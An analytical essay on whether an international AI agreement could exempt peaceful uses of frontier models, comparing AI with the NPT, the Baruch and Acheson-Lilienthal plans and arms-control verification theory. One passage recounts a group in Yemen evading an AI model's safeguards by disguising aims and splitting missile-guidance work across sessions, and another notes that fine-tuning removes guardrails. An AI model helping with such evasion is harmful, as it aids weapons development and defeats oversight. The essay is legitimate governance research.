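# Can an AI agreement exempt peaceful uses? Telling civilian from dangerous uses of general-purpose frontier models

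## The peaceful-use exemption and why frontier AI makes it difficult

A peaceful-use exemption is a clause that allows peaceful uses of a technology that an agreement otherwise restricts. Negotiators use one when the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful or military applications. The best-known example is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, under which most of the world's states gave up nuclear explosives but kept a right to nuclear energy. Researchers and campaigners have since proposed agreements on artificial intelligence that borrow from the NPT. But a single AI model can help design a drug, teach a class and help design a weapon, so it is hard to say what a clause protecting peaceful AI would cover.

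### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear explosives, and in Article III to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits all parties to help one another with equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI also requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

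The right in Article IV holds only "in conformity with Articles I and II", so it does not protect a state that uses a power programme to hide work on a bomb. Applying this condition requires telling a power programme from a bomb programme, which IAEA inspectors do chiefly by keeping track of uranium and plutonium.

States value the exemption enough to disagree about its scope. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) argued in May that the right includes a full national fuel cycle, and accused a group of states of hampering it on proliferation grounds. A full fuel cycle includes uranium enrichment, which can also yield bomb material. The bargain is under strain in other ways too. The review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus, and *Three Strikes*, a commentary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, connects the failures to a sense that the deal has become one-sided.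 Still, the treaty has 191 parties, and in 1968 many people feared that dozens of states would have the bomb within a generation.

### Why an agreement on AI would need an exemption

The case for an AI exemption starts with the benefits that states would lose under broad limits on AI development. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals for such limits envisage an end to them for this reason. A time limit makes the loss easier to accept. An agreement meant to last needs another way to do this, and the obvious candidate is to exempt the uses that provide the benefits.

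Even the strictest proposals make some room for peaceful uses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty to prevent it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation because AI has real benefits and states do not want to fall behind their rivals. A similar text on the website If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a preamble about preserving access to AI's benefits. A note to the preamble cites the NPT's promise that peaceful nuclear applications should be open to all parties.

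Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a deal over advanced AI chips, the specialised processors that developers need in huge numbers. Only states that accept international safeguards on their largest AI projects could import the chips. An international agency would police the safeguards and, like the IAEA, also promote research and the sharing of benefits. The deal offers most to countries without a leading AI company. These countries have reason to bargain hard. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that AI's present course risks shutting out billions of people, especially in what they call Global Majority countries.

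In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One explanation for the plan's failure, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI agreement that asked most countries to stay behind and protected nothing they wanted would invite the same suspicion.

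Hatz also reports the standard objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. That breadth makes protecting peaceful uses far more valuable than it was in 1968, when the main thing at stake was one energy industry. It also means that an exemption as generous as Article IV might leave very little for the agreement to restrict.

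### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make one. The model is a neural network, a very large web of connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which training changes. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

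Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, images or other data. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce its errors, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A common measure of a training run's scale is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. MIRI's draft would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI cites a 2025 estimate that about 30 models had already used more than ten times that.

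The next step is fine-tuning, which is further, much cheaper training that adapts the finished model, for instance to reading radiological images. Developers also use it to shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. People can then run the model to get answers, which is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, so the model that answers a chemist's question has exactly the same weights as the one that answered the previous user.

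Two further distinctions matter for any agreement. The first is between a model and the finished product it is part of. ChatGPT, for example, combines models with an interface, web access and filters that can block harmful requests. The second is between hosted and open-weight models. People use a hosted model by sending requests to computers that the operator controls, and they never receive the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report* says open-weight models benefit research and poorer organisations, but their developers cannot recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and people can run them without anyone monitoring the use.

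### Three people, one model

Suppose three people use the same frontier model. A medicinal chemist asks how to change a promising compound so that the body absorbs it better, and for a program to analyse the test results. A teacher asks for a lesson on the physics of flight. A weapons designer asks for help with software that will steer a missile. All three requests may go to the same data centre, and all three draw on the model's general abilities in science, explanation and programming.

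The designer has real counterparts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes misuse in seven areas in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), including the development of conventional weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* lists the weapons-software cases as three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. *Using AI for Weapons Development*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), quotes the Yemen case at length. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, an ordinary commercial programming assistant, in place of human engineers to work on guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through. The company has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, and a test firing appears to have failed.

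The American nuclear weapons laboratories also use general-purpose models. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on a classified supercomputer that the laboratories share. The planned work included research on how plutonium ages. OpenAI had built o3 as a general-purpose model, and the laboratories were already using the company's models for hundreds of scientific and security purposes.

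General skills seem to carry over to weapons work without much help. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested general-purpose models on simulated tasks in both fields. The models did some things that had previously required scarce experts, although all of them struggled with the hardest weapons tasks. Open-weight models behind the frontier also showed worrying ability. The tasks were simulated, and building a real weapon still takes materials and a workshop, but the results suggest that a developer can produce a militarily useful model without intending to.

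### Three claims about telling uses apart

People who say that nobody can separate peaceful AI from dangerous AI may mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

They may mean that the object is the same. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that no "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones, and that a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. For the three users above, this is true of the weights but less true of the finished system. A company can sell schools a version with strict filters and a narrow range of subjects, and an arms manufacturer can fine-tune its own version until it is a recognisably different model.

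Or they may mean that the object is easy to convert from one use to the other. A country that buys reactor fuel from abroad and has no enrichment plant would need a long industrial project to make a bomb. Klyman and Piliero argue that a little fine-tuning removes an AI model's guardrails, so even companies that keep their models closed can offer few assurances. The evidence for this is stronger where users hold the weights. Under hosted access, the operator can inspect the training data a customer submits or refuse to fine-tune at all. The group in Yemen had to disguise its aims and divide its work across many sessions, and it still met refusals. These obstacles are real, but small compared with having to build an enrichment plant.

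The remaining possibility is that an outsider cannot see how the model is being used. This depends largely on who the outsider is. Anthropic could read the requests from Yemen, and saw the group return within hours of its failed test to ask what had gone wrong. A foreign inspector at the data centre would have seen only racks of computers drawing power. The model at Los Alamos runs on a classified network, so a rival government sees even less. If a weapons designer runs an open-weight model on private machines, there may be no outside observer at all.

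Either of these claims can be true without the other. A lorry can carry flour or artillery shells, and switching between them takes an hour of loading, but a border guard can open the back and look. Conversely, a laboratory might fine-tune a model for weapons work until no teacher would want it, then keep it on a sealed server. The model would differ from a civilian one, but an inspector could not see the difference. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the indistinguishability argument in its strongest form: civilian and military AI are identical technologies in different settings, so restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible" and verification cannot work. But even if the technologies are identical, a verifier might be able to observe how they are used. Ruling that out takes a separate argument about access to data centres and records of use.

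The difference matters to treaty drafters because each claim creates a problem for a different kind of clause. If the same model serves both peaceful and dangerous uses, a list of forbidden models will also forbid the ones chemists and teachers use. If a state can easily convert a model from peaceful to dangerous use, its peaceful record today is weak evidence of what it will do next month. If outsiders can't see how a model is used, a ban on harmful use may be clear but impossible to check. This last problem is closest to what arms-control scholars call distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian use from its military use.

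### Which uses would the exemption protect?

Even if an inspector could see every request, the parties would still have to agree on what to forbid, and the term "dual-use" doesn't settle that. *Double-edged tech*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that the term has two meanings. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, applies it to goods with both civilian and military uses. A US rule on pathogen research applies it to work that might affect public health, crops, the environment or national security, whether or not the military is involved.

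The division between civilian and military use therefore differs from the division between benign and malicious use. The research at Los Alamos is military but lawful, since the United States is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and the treaty does not forbid such a state to study its own plutonium. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* presents the company's nuclear security work as a way to reduce the risk of nuclear war, subject to a selective review of each use. A rival government might see the same project as a threat. Anthropic describes civilian misuse by commercial spyware vendors and by a network of fake dating apps that defraud their users.

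The weapons designer in the example is making a military use of the model, which may be entirely legal if the designer works for a national laboratory. The same requests could be illegal if the designer worked for an armed group under an arms embargo. The chemist is still a civilian after deciding to make a poison. An exemption for civilian use would therefore cover the poisoner and the fraudsters but not the national laboratory. An exemption for benign use would exclude the poisoner, but someone would have to judge which uses are benign, and the nuclear powers are unlikely to let one another decide.

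A third division, between safe and unsafe systems, does not depend on what users want. The *International AI Safety Report* classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, and defines it as an AI system operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control. Loss of control is not a kind of use, and it could happen to a system whose only customers were teachers and medicinal chemists, or during testing, before the system had any customers.

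How far an agreement can rely on a peaceful-use exemption depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. If the parties mainly fear that people will use AI to design weapons, it makes sense to ask what a model is used for, even if that may be hard to find out. MIRI's draft addresses the other danger, AI that nobody controls, and its limits apply to large training runs whatever the developer intends. A treaty body may authorise a specialised run for narrow medical purposes, but the developer would have to ask for permission, whereas a state that wants a power reactor can claim a right to one.

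## What makes two uses hard to tell apart, and when that defeats an agreement

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have agreed to limit many weapons. Rockets carry satellites as well as warheads, and shipyards build ferries as well as battleships, but treaties have limited both missiles and navies. Dual use alone is therefore not enough to defeat an agreement. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a theory of when dual use does prevent agreement, and several later writers on AI have built on it.

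### What inspectors need to see, and what else they learn

Vaynman and Volpe's theory starts from a trade-off that Vaynman had earlier described with Andrew Coe. Parties to an arms agreement need enough information about one another to catch cheating, but the same information can help an enemy plan an attack. They will sign only if some level of monitoring is both sufficient to catch cheating and safe to allow. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of the technology help determine whether such a level exists.

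Distinguishability fixes how much monitoring the parties need. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical properties. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, whereas the germs used in biological weapons are microscopic.
- Development path. Military and civilian versions may come from the same equipment and methods, or from quite different ones.
- Deployment pattern. In the 1970s Soviet missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets stood on well-known open launch sites.
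- Speed of conversion. The longer it takes to turn a civilian version into a military one, the more time rivals have to notice.

If the two uses look alike on these attributes, a state can pass off a banned use as a permitted one. Its rivals then need better spying or more intrusive inspections.

Integration determines how much sensitive information monitoring reveals. It is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, which depends on the range of tasks the technology performs and how cheap each additional unit is. Suppose two states ban armed drones and let inspectors into each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors may spot weaknesses that unarmed military drones share. They learn how many drones the country could build in a war, and which factories to bomb. They may also see a power system that their own manufacturers would like to copy. Inspecting a uranium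 plant reveals much less, because inspectors there learn mostly about uranium.

Scoring each feature as high or low gives four combinations.

| | Niche technology: inspections give little away | Widely integrated technology: inspections give much away |
|---|---|---|
| Uses easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets since 1970. Few obstacles to an agreement. | Warships. States rely on their own intelligence or allow tightly limited inspections. |
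| Uses hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material. States need intrusive inspections and can afford to accept them. | Satellites since 1970. States need intrusive inspections and cannot afford to accept them. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last cell a "dead zone" for arms control.

### Testing the theory on 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed the 24 technologies they found that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution, from torpedoes to cyber weapons. They checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. In a case study of each technology, the coder followed a common code book to define the technology, divide its history into periods, score each period on both features, and record what happened when states tried to limit the weapon. Some technologies changed over time,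 so the 24 technologies became 29 episodes. Drones, for example, entered the dead zone in 2006, when the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial licence for them.

Only rockets after 1970 and satellites before 1970 fall in the easiest category, where uses were easy to tell apart and the technology was not widely integrated. Both led to agreements. In sixteen other episodes, uses were easy to tell apart but the technology was widely integrated, and many of these led to limits of some kind. In eight instances the parties relied entirely on their own intelligence. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, since spies could recognise a battleship under construction.

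In the six episodes involving niche technologies whose uses were hard to tell apart, states reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early firearms, rockets before 1970 or hypersonic vehicles. The dead zone contains five episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. These produced one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing verification system.

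Satellites are the most detailed example of the theory. In the 1960s, reconnaissance satellites tended to fly over the poles, and an American analyst could usually identify the type of a Soviet spacecraft from public information. In 1967, the two superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It has no inspections, because American officials trusted their own intelligence. Spacecraft later became better at manoeuvring and docking, so the same craft could approach a satellite to repair it or to wreck it. Meanwhile, armies and businesses came to depend on satellites for many more tasks.

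Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79 and twice more in the 1980s. Soviet negotiators kept asking to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also destroy satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they would disclose too much.

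Bad relations between the superpowers cannot fully explain why the anti-satellite talks stalled. During those talks, in June 1979, the same two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles, and they agreed to elaborate missile inspections in 1987 and 1991. The history of rockets also supports the theory. An attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, when the Soviet military and space programmes shared boosters and launch sites and Moscow refused inspections. By the early 1970s missiles had moved into silos and space rockets had grown larger. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this more to the change in the rockets than to any improvement in spy satellites. How easily two uses of a technology can be told apart can therefore change with decisions that engineers and generals make for other reasons.

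### How much the test can prove

Case studies like these are good at showing how a problem arose, and the archives do record officials worrying about what the theory predicts they would. But case studies are less useful for judging how much the problem mattered compared with other factors. Vaynman and Volpe make their claim with all else equal, a condition rarely met in arms control.

The scores are also judgements about cases whose outcomes were already known. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as having narrow military roles and very widespread related civilian technologies, yet they class chemical technology as niche and modern biotechnology as integrated. There may be good reasons for this, but each classification matches how the corresponding treaty turned out, and another coder might have classified them differently.

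It can also be unclear whether governments mean what they say about verification. A government that wants a weapon has a reason to call a ban on it unverifiable, and the United States successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985, the year after the report to Congress. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls a similar ambiguity in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Moscow had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science; each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

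The dead zone is best read as a serious handicap to agreement. Five episodes are too few to show that agreement is impossible, and one of them did produce a weak treaty.

### Scoring a frontier model

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies distinguishability to foundation models, a class that includes frontier models. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, follows a model through four stages: training inputs, the resulting capabilities, the systems people build around the model, and deployment. Combining these stages with Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes gives a more useful answer than a single score.

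A model's weights are a file, and its size and format don't reveal whether the model will be used to plan lessons or air raids. Hickey points out that the file is also small enough that moving it is hard to detect. The use is easier to identify once the model is built into a weapon, because a missile has a limited range and is expensive to repurpose, whichever model steers it. Hickey therefore rates the distinguishability of hardware as high and that of software as medium.

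Civilian and military AI share almost all of their development path. Hickey rates distinguishability as low for training data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for computing power. Computing power rates slightly higher because battlefield equipment often needs durable, reliable chips more than fast ones, though a military research laboratory can use ordinary chips. The paths begin to separate at fine-tuning. An inspector can learn far more about a developer's plans from satellite images in which missile launchers are labelled than from a copy of the public internet.

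Civilian and military uses differ most in how models are deployed. A military drone may need a small model on board because it cannot wait for answers from a distant data centre or carry much computing equipment. An office assistant has neither constraint, so the models for the two jobs may diverge. Hickey expects much less difference in science, engineering and military research, and the use of o3 at Los Alamos supports this.

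A civilian model can be converted quickly because fine-tuning takes little compute. Often the model needs no conversion, as the group in Yemen found. Getting a model into regular military service takes longer, since armed forces have to test it, train people to use it and connect it to existing equipment.

Hickey also suggests thinking of conversion as a ratio. If military capabilities improve by *y* percent when civilian ones improve by *x* percent, a *y*/*x* close to 1 means that civilian progress brings about equal military progress. In July 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low because models were too unreliable for most military work. That judgement is now dated, given the work at Los Alamos and Anthropic's 2026 weapons tests. The ratio helps frame the question, but nobody has a common scale for measuring *x* and *y*.

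General ability also makes it harder for a state to signal limited intentions. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles but poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to deploy it, since it posed little threat to Russia's missiles and was plainly aimed at Iran's. An AI model that could predict the path of a medium-range missile might also be able to predict that of a long-range one. Russia could still take some reassurance from the interceptor's need for new hardware, but no longer any from the limits of its software.

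Integration is easier to assess. Hickey cites an estimate that applications built on foundation models could help with around half the tasks in the economy, and lists military uses including intelligence analysis, planning and offensive cyber operations. Once a developer has trained a model, each further use costs little compared with the training.

But this score is for using AI. Training a frontier model looks more like a niche industry, because it is expensive and few organisations do it. Vaynman and Volpe similarly narrowed the nuclear case, scoring the production of bomb material rather than everything that involves radioactivity. An agreement's prospects may depend on which part of AI the negotiators choose to control.

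### Is nuclear technology any easier to separate?

People often explain why AI is hard to control by contrasting it with nuclear technology. A table in *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists nuclear technology as separable, because of enrichment, and AI as inseparable. The text is more cautious and describes nuclear programmes as having only "some separability", on the grounds that civilian reactors use low-enriched uranium while bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Hickey likewise writes that nuclear technology has "clear delineations" between weapons and power.

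Vaynman and Volpe disagree. They give nuclear technology a low score for distinguishability, and all four attributes support that score. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with 3 to 5 percent fissile atoms, and the plant that enriches uranium to this level can keep going until it is usable in a bomb. The CIA warned in 1957 that a country with a sizeable civilian programme would need relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme. A 1963 intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

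Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different things. An inspector inside an enrichment plant can tell today's reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. The plant itself reveals little about what its owner will make next year, and a satellite cannot see inside it. The separation people now see between civilian and military nuclear technology therefore depends heavily on inspectors having access. States accepted the inspections behind the NPT partly because they put little at risk outside nuclear technology. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about the rest of their country's defences.

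On Vaynman and Volpe's scores, civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart for both AI and nuclear technology, and the main difference between the two technologies is integration. This is a useful correction to the usual contrast, but a score of "low" for distinguishability covers both technologies whose uses inspectors can tell apart once they get inside and those whose uses they would struggle to tell apart even then.

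*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent capable of revealing harmful outcomes in advance. Methods for studying what happens inside neural networks do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. An inspector could count the computing operations (FLOP) used in a training run, but the count would not show whether the model was medical or military. Hickey calls controls on computing power a coarse tool for this reason.

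Copying makes matters worse because it leaves the original file of a model's weights unchanged. Careful accounting can reveal that uranium is missing from a store, but an inspector can confirm that a company still has its model without learning who else has it.

AI does leave good evidence of its use in one important case, hosted access, where the operator can keep records of requests and answers. A foreign inspector might be able to use those records to tell a chemist from a weapons designer. But the inspector would also be reading the records of every other customer, possibly including the host country's own government. Here integration is the main obstacle, as Vaynman and Volpe's scores imply.

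### The verdict on AI, and the view from outside a data centre

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military and civilian systems to look the same from outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Verification would therefore require access to the systems' inner workings, which states would refuse because even a limited look might expose other weapons or commercial products that use the same technology. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states govern behaviour instead of capabilities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same two features and reaches a similar but more limited conclusion, that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI "in general".

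"Insurmountable" is stronger than the evidence allows. AI is not one of the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied. They excluded components, technologies that enhance other weapons, and means of production, and a frontier model can be any of these. They did score some of the excluded technologies as an illustration, and rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No arms control agreement limits either, but they declined to count such cases in favour of their theory because states had little to gain from limiting these technologies. The lack of treaties on computers is therefore little evidence of what states would do if they came to fear AI as much as MIRI does.

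States have occasionally submitted, unwillingly, to inspection of integrated technology whose civilian and military uses were hard to tell apart. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to separate general-use machinery from machinery for making weapons. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both, and one firm made artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors resorted to repeated surprise visits. Germany accepted this because it had lost the war, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept similar terms.

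A more promising reply is that part of AI is easy to see. Daley observes that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical industrial installation that needs a great deal of power and cooling, and that its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. The monitors would only need to know that a large run was taking place, which is much easier to establish than what the model was for.

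Inspectors could learn more than they need to verify compliance. According to Daley, the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Someone checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A state that fears this will restrict access. Its rival will then be less sure that the state is complying and will ask for more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better analysis software may not help, because it can extract more secrets from the same data.

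Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring equipment would report only whether a state is complying, and the inspected state could check what information had left the building. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but it is unknown whether the approach would work against a hostile government.

In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a limit on large training runs would put AI in roughly the same position as warships: violations would be fairly easy to recognise, but inspections would reveal a lot of sensitive information. States have reached agreements in that position. But the naval treaties could limit battleships without restricting merchant ships, because the two were easy to tell apart. A limit on training runs would restrict medical and military models alike. If the parties then exempted runs with a peaceful purpose, monitors would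 have to establish what each run was for, which would put the agreement back in the dead zone.

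## How nuclear, chemical and biological agreements drew the line

Earlier negotiators also had to regulate things with both peaceful and harmful uses. A reactor can make electricity and plutonium at once. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A laboratory working on a vaccine may have to keep the germ that the vaccine protects against. Negotiators did not find a version of the whole technology in any of these fields that was useful in peace and useless in war. They drew the line using some fact about the material, the equipment or the people in charge of it, and the agreements have generally been easier to check where that fact was solid. Whether the same methods could work for AI depends on whether frontier models have a similar fact to rely on.

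### Sorting atomic activities into safe and dangerous

In January 1946 the new United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the American government had to decide what to propose to it. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee that worked out a policy. It took technical advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Their work produced the U.S. Department of State's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946.

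The consultants considered an agreement, much like a peaceful-use exemption, that would let countries run reactors for heat or power but forbid them to put the resulting plutonium in bombs. They concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security against diversion. As long as rival nations ran the reactors, only good faith and international policing would keep the plutonium out of weapons, and the ban itself would tempt governments to cheat.

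The test in the U.S. Department of State report was therefore based on what an activity made physically possible, not on the operator's intentions. Making a bomb involves three major problems: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the type of uranium used in bombs) of suitable quality, and turning it into a weapon. An activity was dangerous if it solved any one of these problems, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations". It was safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb.

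Under this strict test, a uranium mine counted as dangerous because it supplied the raw material for a bomb, even though it could not produce one without enrichment plants and weapons factories. But the consultants saw no need to worry about amounts of material much smaller than a weapon requires, or about plants that produced it at a similarly low rate.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed radioactive tracers as safe, since doctors and scientists use them only to follow a substance through a body or an experiment. It also classed as safe small research reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which a bomb-maker could not readily use. Large power reactors with the same sort of fuel were a marginal case, safe only if someone supervised their design, construction and operation. The dangerous activities were uranium mining and refining, enrichment, plutonium production, and research on atomic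 explosives.

Only dangerous plants could make the fuel for safe power reactors. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require roughly another kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of all atomic power would have to stay out of national and private hands. More generally, they found that no safeguards could guarantee that an atomic energy programme wouldn't make bomb material if its operators wanted to. A particular activity could be safe whatever its operators wanted, but only while someone else carried out the dangerous ones. Similarly, a tutoring program built on a frontier model may be harmless, but a developer has to train the general-purpose model it runs on first.

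The consultants proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants, while countries and companies could do the rest under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to work out why a country was mining uranium, because any mining outside the authority would be illegal and would itself be a "red light", even without evidence that the ore was going into weapons. The same would apply to a plutonium reactor, whatever its builder planned to do with it.

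A legal decision would thus have removed the ambiguity, but enforcing it would have depended on physical facts. Every foreseeable route to atomic energy started with uranium, and rich deposits existed in relatively few places. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants warned that the size of these plants was "not a law of nature" and that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". This was one reason they wanted the proposed authority itself to do research and run plants, since a body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. They also opposed giving it a monopoly over all atomic energy work, because people would resent the restrictions and the plan would lose support.

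The plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the UN commission in June 1946, and the Soviet Union made very different proposals five days later. The commission admitted deadlock in May 1948, and talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, criticises the American side for relying too heavily on its technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements. The failure shows little about whether the technical line would have held, but it does suggest that a rival may reject even a carefully drawn line if it requires too many concessions.

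### Denaturing buys time

Denaturing means altering a dual-use material so that it still works for peaceful uses but can't readily be used in weapons. The idea attracted public attention in 1946 but was also misunderstood by some, partly because secrecy rules kept the technical details out of print. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, called together some of its leading scientists to clarify the idea. Twelve of them, including Robert Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg, signed a statement that the U.S. Department of State released on 9 April.

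A producer denatures a bomb material by mixing in another isotope of the same element that makes it a poor explosive. Isotopes are versions of an element whose atoms differ in mass. They can behave very differently in nuclear reactions but behave alike in chemical ones, so no ordinary chemical process can remove the added isotope. Removing it requires a separation plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Similarly, ordinary reactor fuel today can't work as a bomb because nearly all of it is uranium-238.

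Denaturing is possible because, as the scientists put it, the properties that make a material useful as an explosive differ to some extent from those that make it useful in peacetime. If bombs and reactors depended on exactly the same properties, any treatment that spoiled the material for bombs would spoil it for reactors too.

The scientists estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or some months if the plants were ready to run. They advised against relying on denaturing for even a year's delay unless there was reasonable assurance that nobody had such plants. With some materials, they added, denaturing would not prevent a bomb but only make it much less effective. They wrote that a system of control based solely on denaturing could not provide adequate safety, and the Acheson-Lilienthal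 report had never claimed it could.

Denaturing was therefore a way to gain time, and how much depended on what inspectors knew about other plants. A year's warning is still valuable because other states can use it to respond. The nearest counterpart in AI is data filtering, in which a developer removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Its value would similarly depend on how slow, costly and visible restoring the missing knowledge would be.

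### The NPT bans the device and counts the material

The 1968 NPT left reactors and enrichment plants under national control, relying on national promises and international inspection. Lilienthal's consultants had rejected a similar arrangement. The treaty's firmest prohibition is on the explosive itself, the last stage of the process.

Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" but not their ingredients. The text published by UNODA sets no limit on how much uranium or plutonium states without nuclear weapons may hold for peaceful purposes, or on how highly they may enrich the uranium. Instead, Article III requires safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, inside or outside main nuclear facilities. Exporters may not supply these states with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed for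 making it, unless the material comes under safeguards.

This division works because a bomb is a distinct object that no power station needs, and because its essential ingredients are scarce and measurable. An inspector who finds less plutonium than the records show has reason for alarm, even without knowing the government's intentions. Copying a model's weights, by contrast, leaves the original intact, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

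Even for nuclear material, inspections can detect diversion but cannot stop a state from openly building up material and plants and then changing its mind. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Before giving notice, a party may lawfully run separation plants under inspection. In that situation, the scientists of 1946 expected a delay of only some months.

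The treaty is much stricter about explosives. Article II covers nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", with no exception for purpose, and Article IV protects only activities that conform to Article II. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for large civil works such as digging canals, but the exemption in Article IV does not cover devices built for that purpose. A device powerful enough to dig a canal could also destroy a city, so the treaty treats it like a weapon.

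Negotiators still wanted non-nuclear states to benefit from peaceful nuclear explosions. Under Article V, states with nuclear weapons would make these explosions available to the others under international observation, at a price that was as low as possible and excluded research and development. A country could then have a canal dug with nuclear explosives, for example, without possessing any itself.

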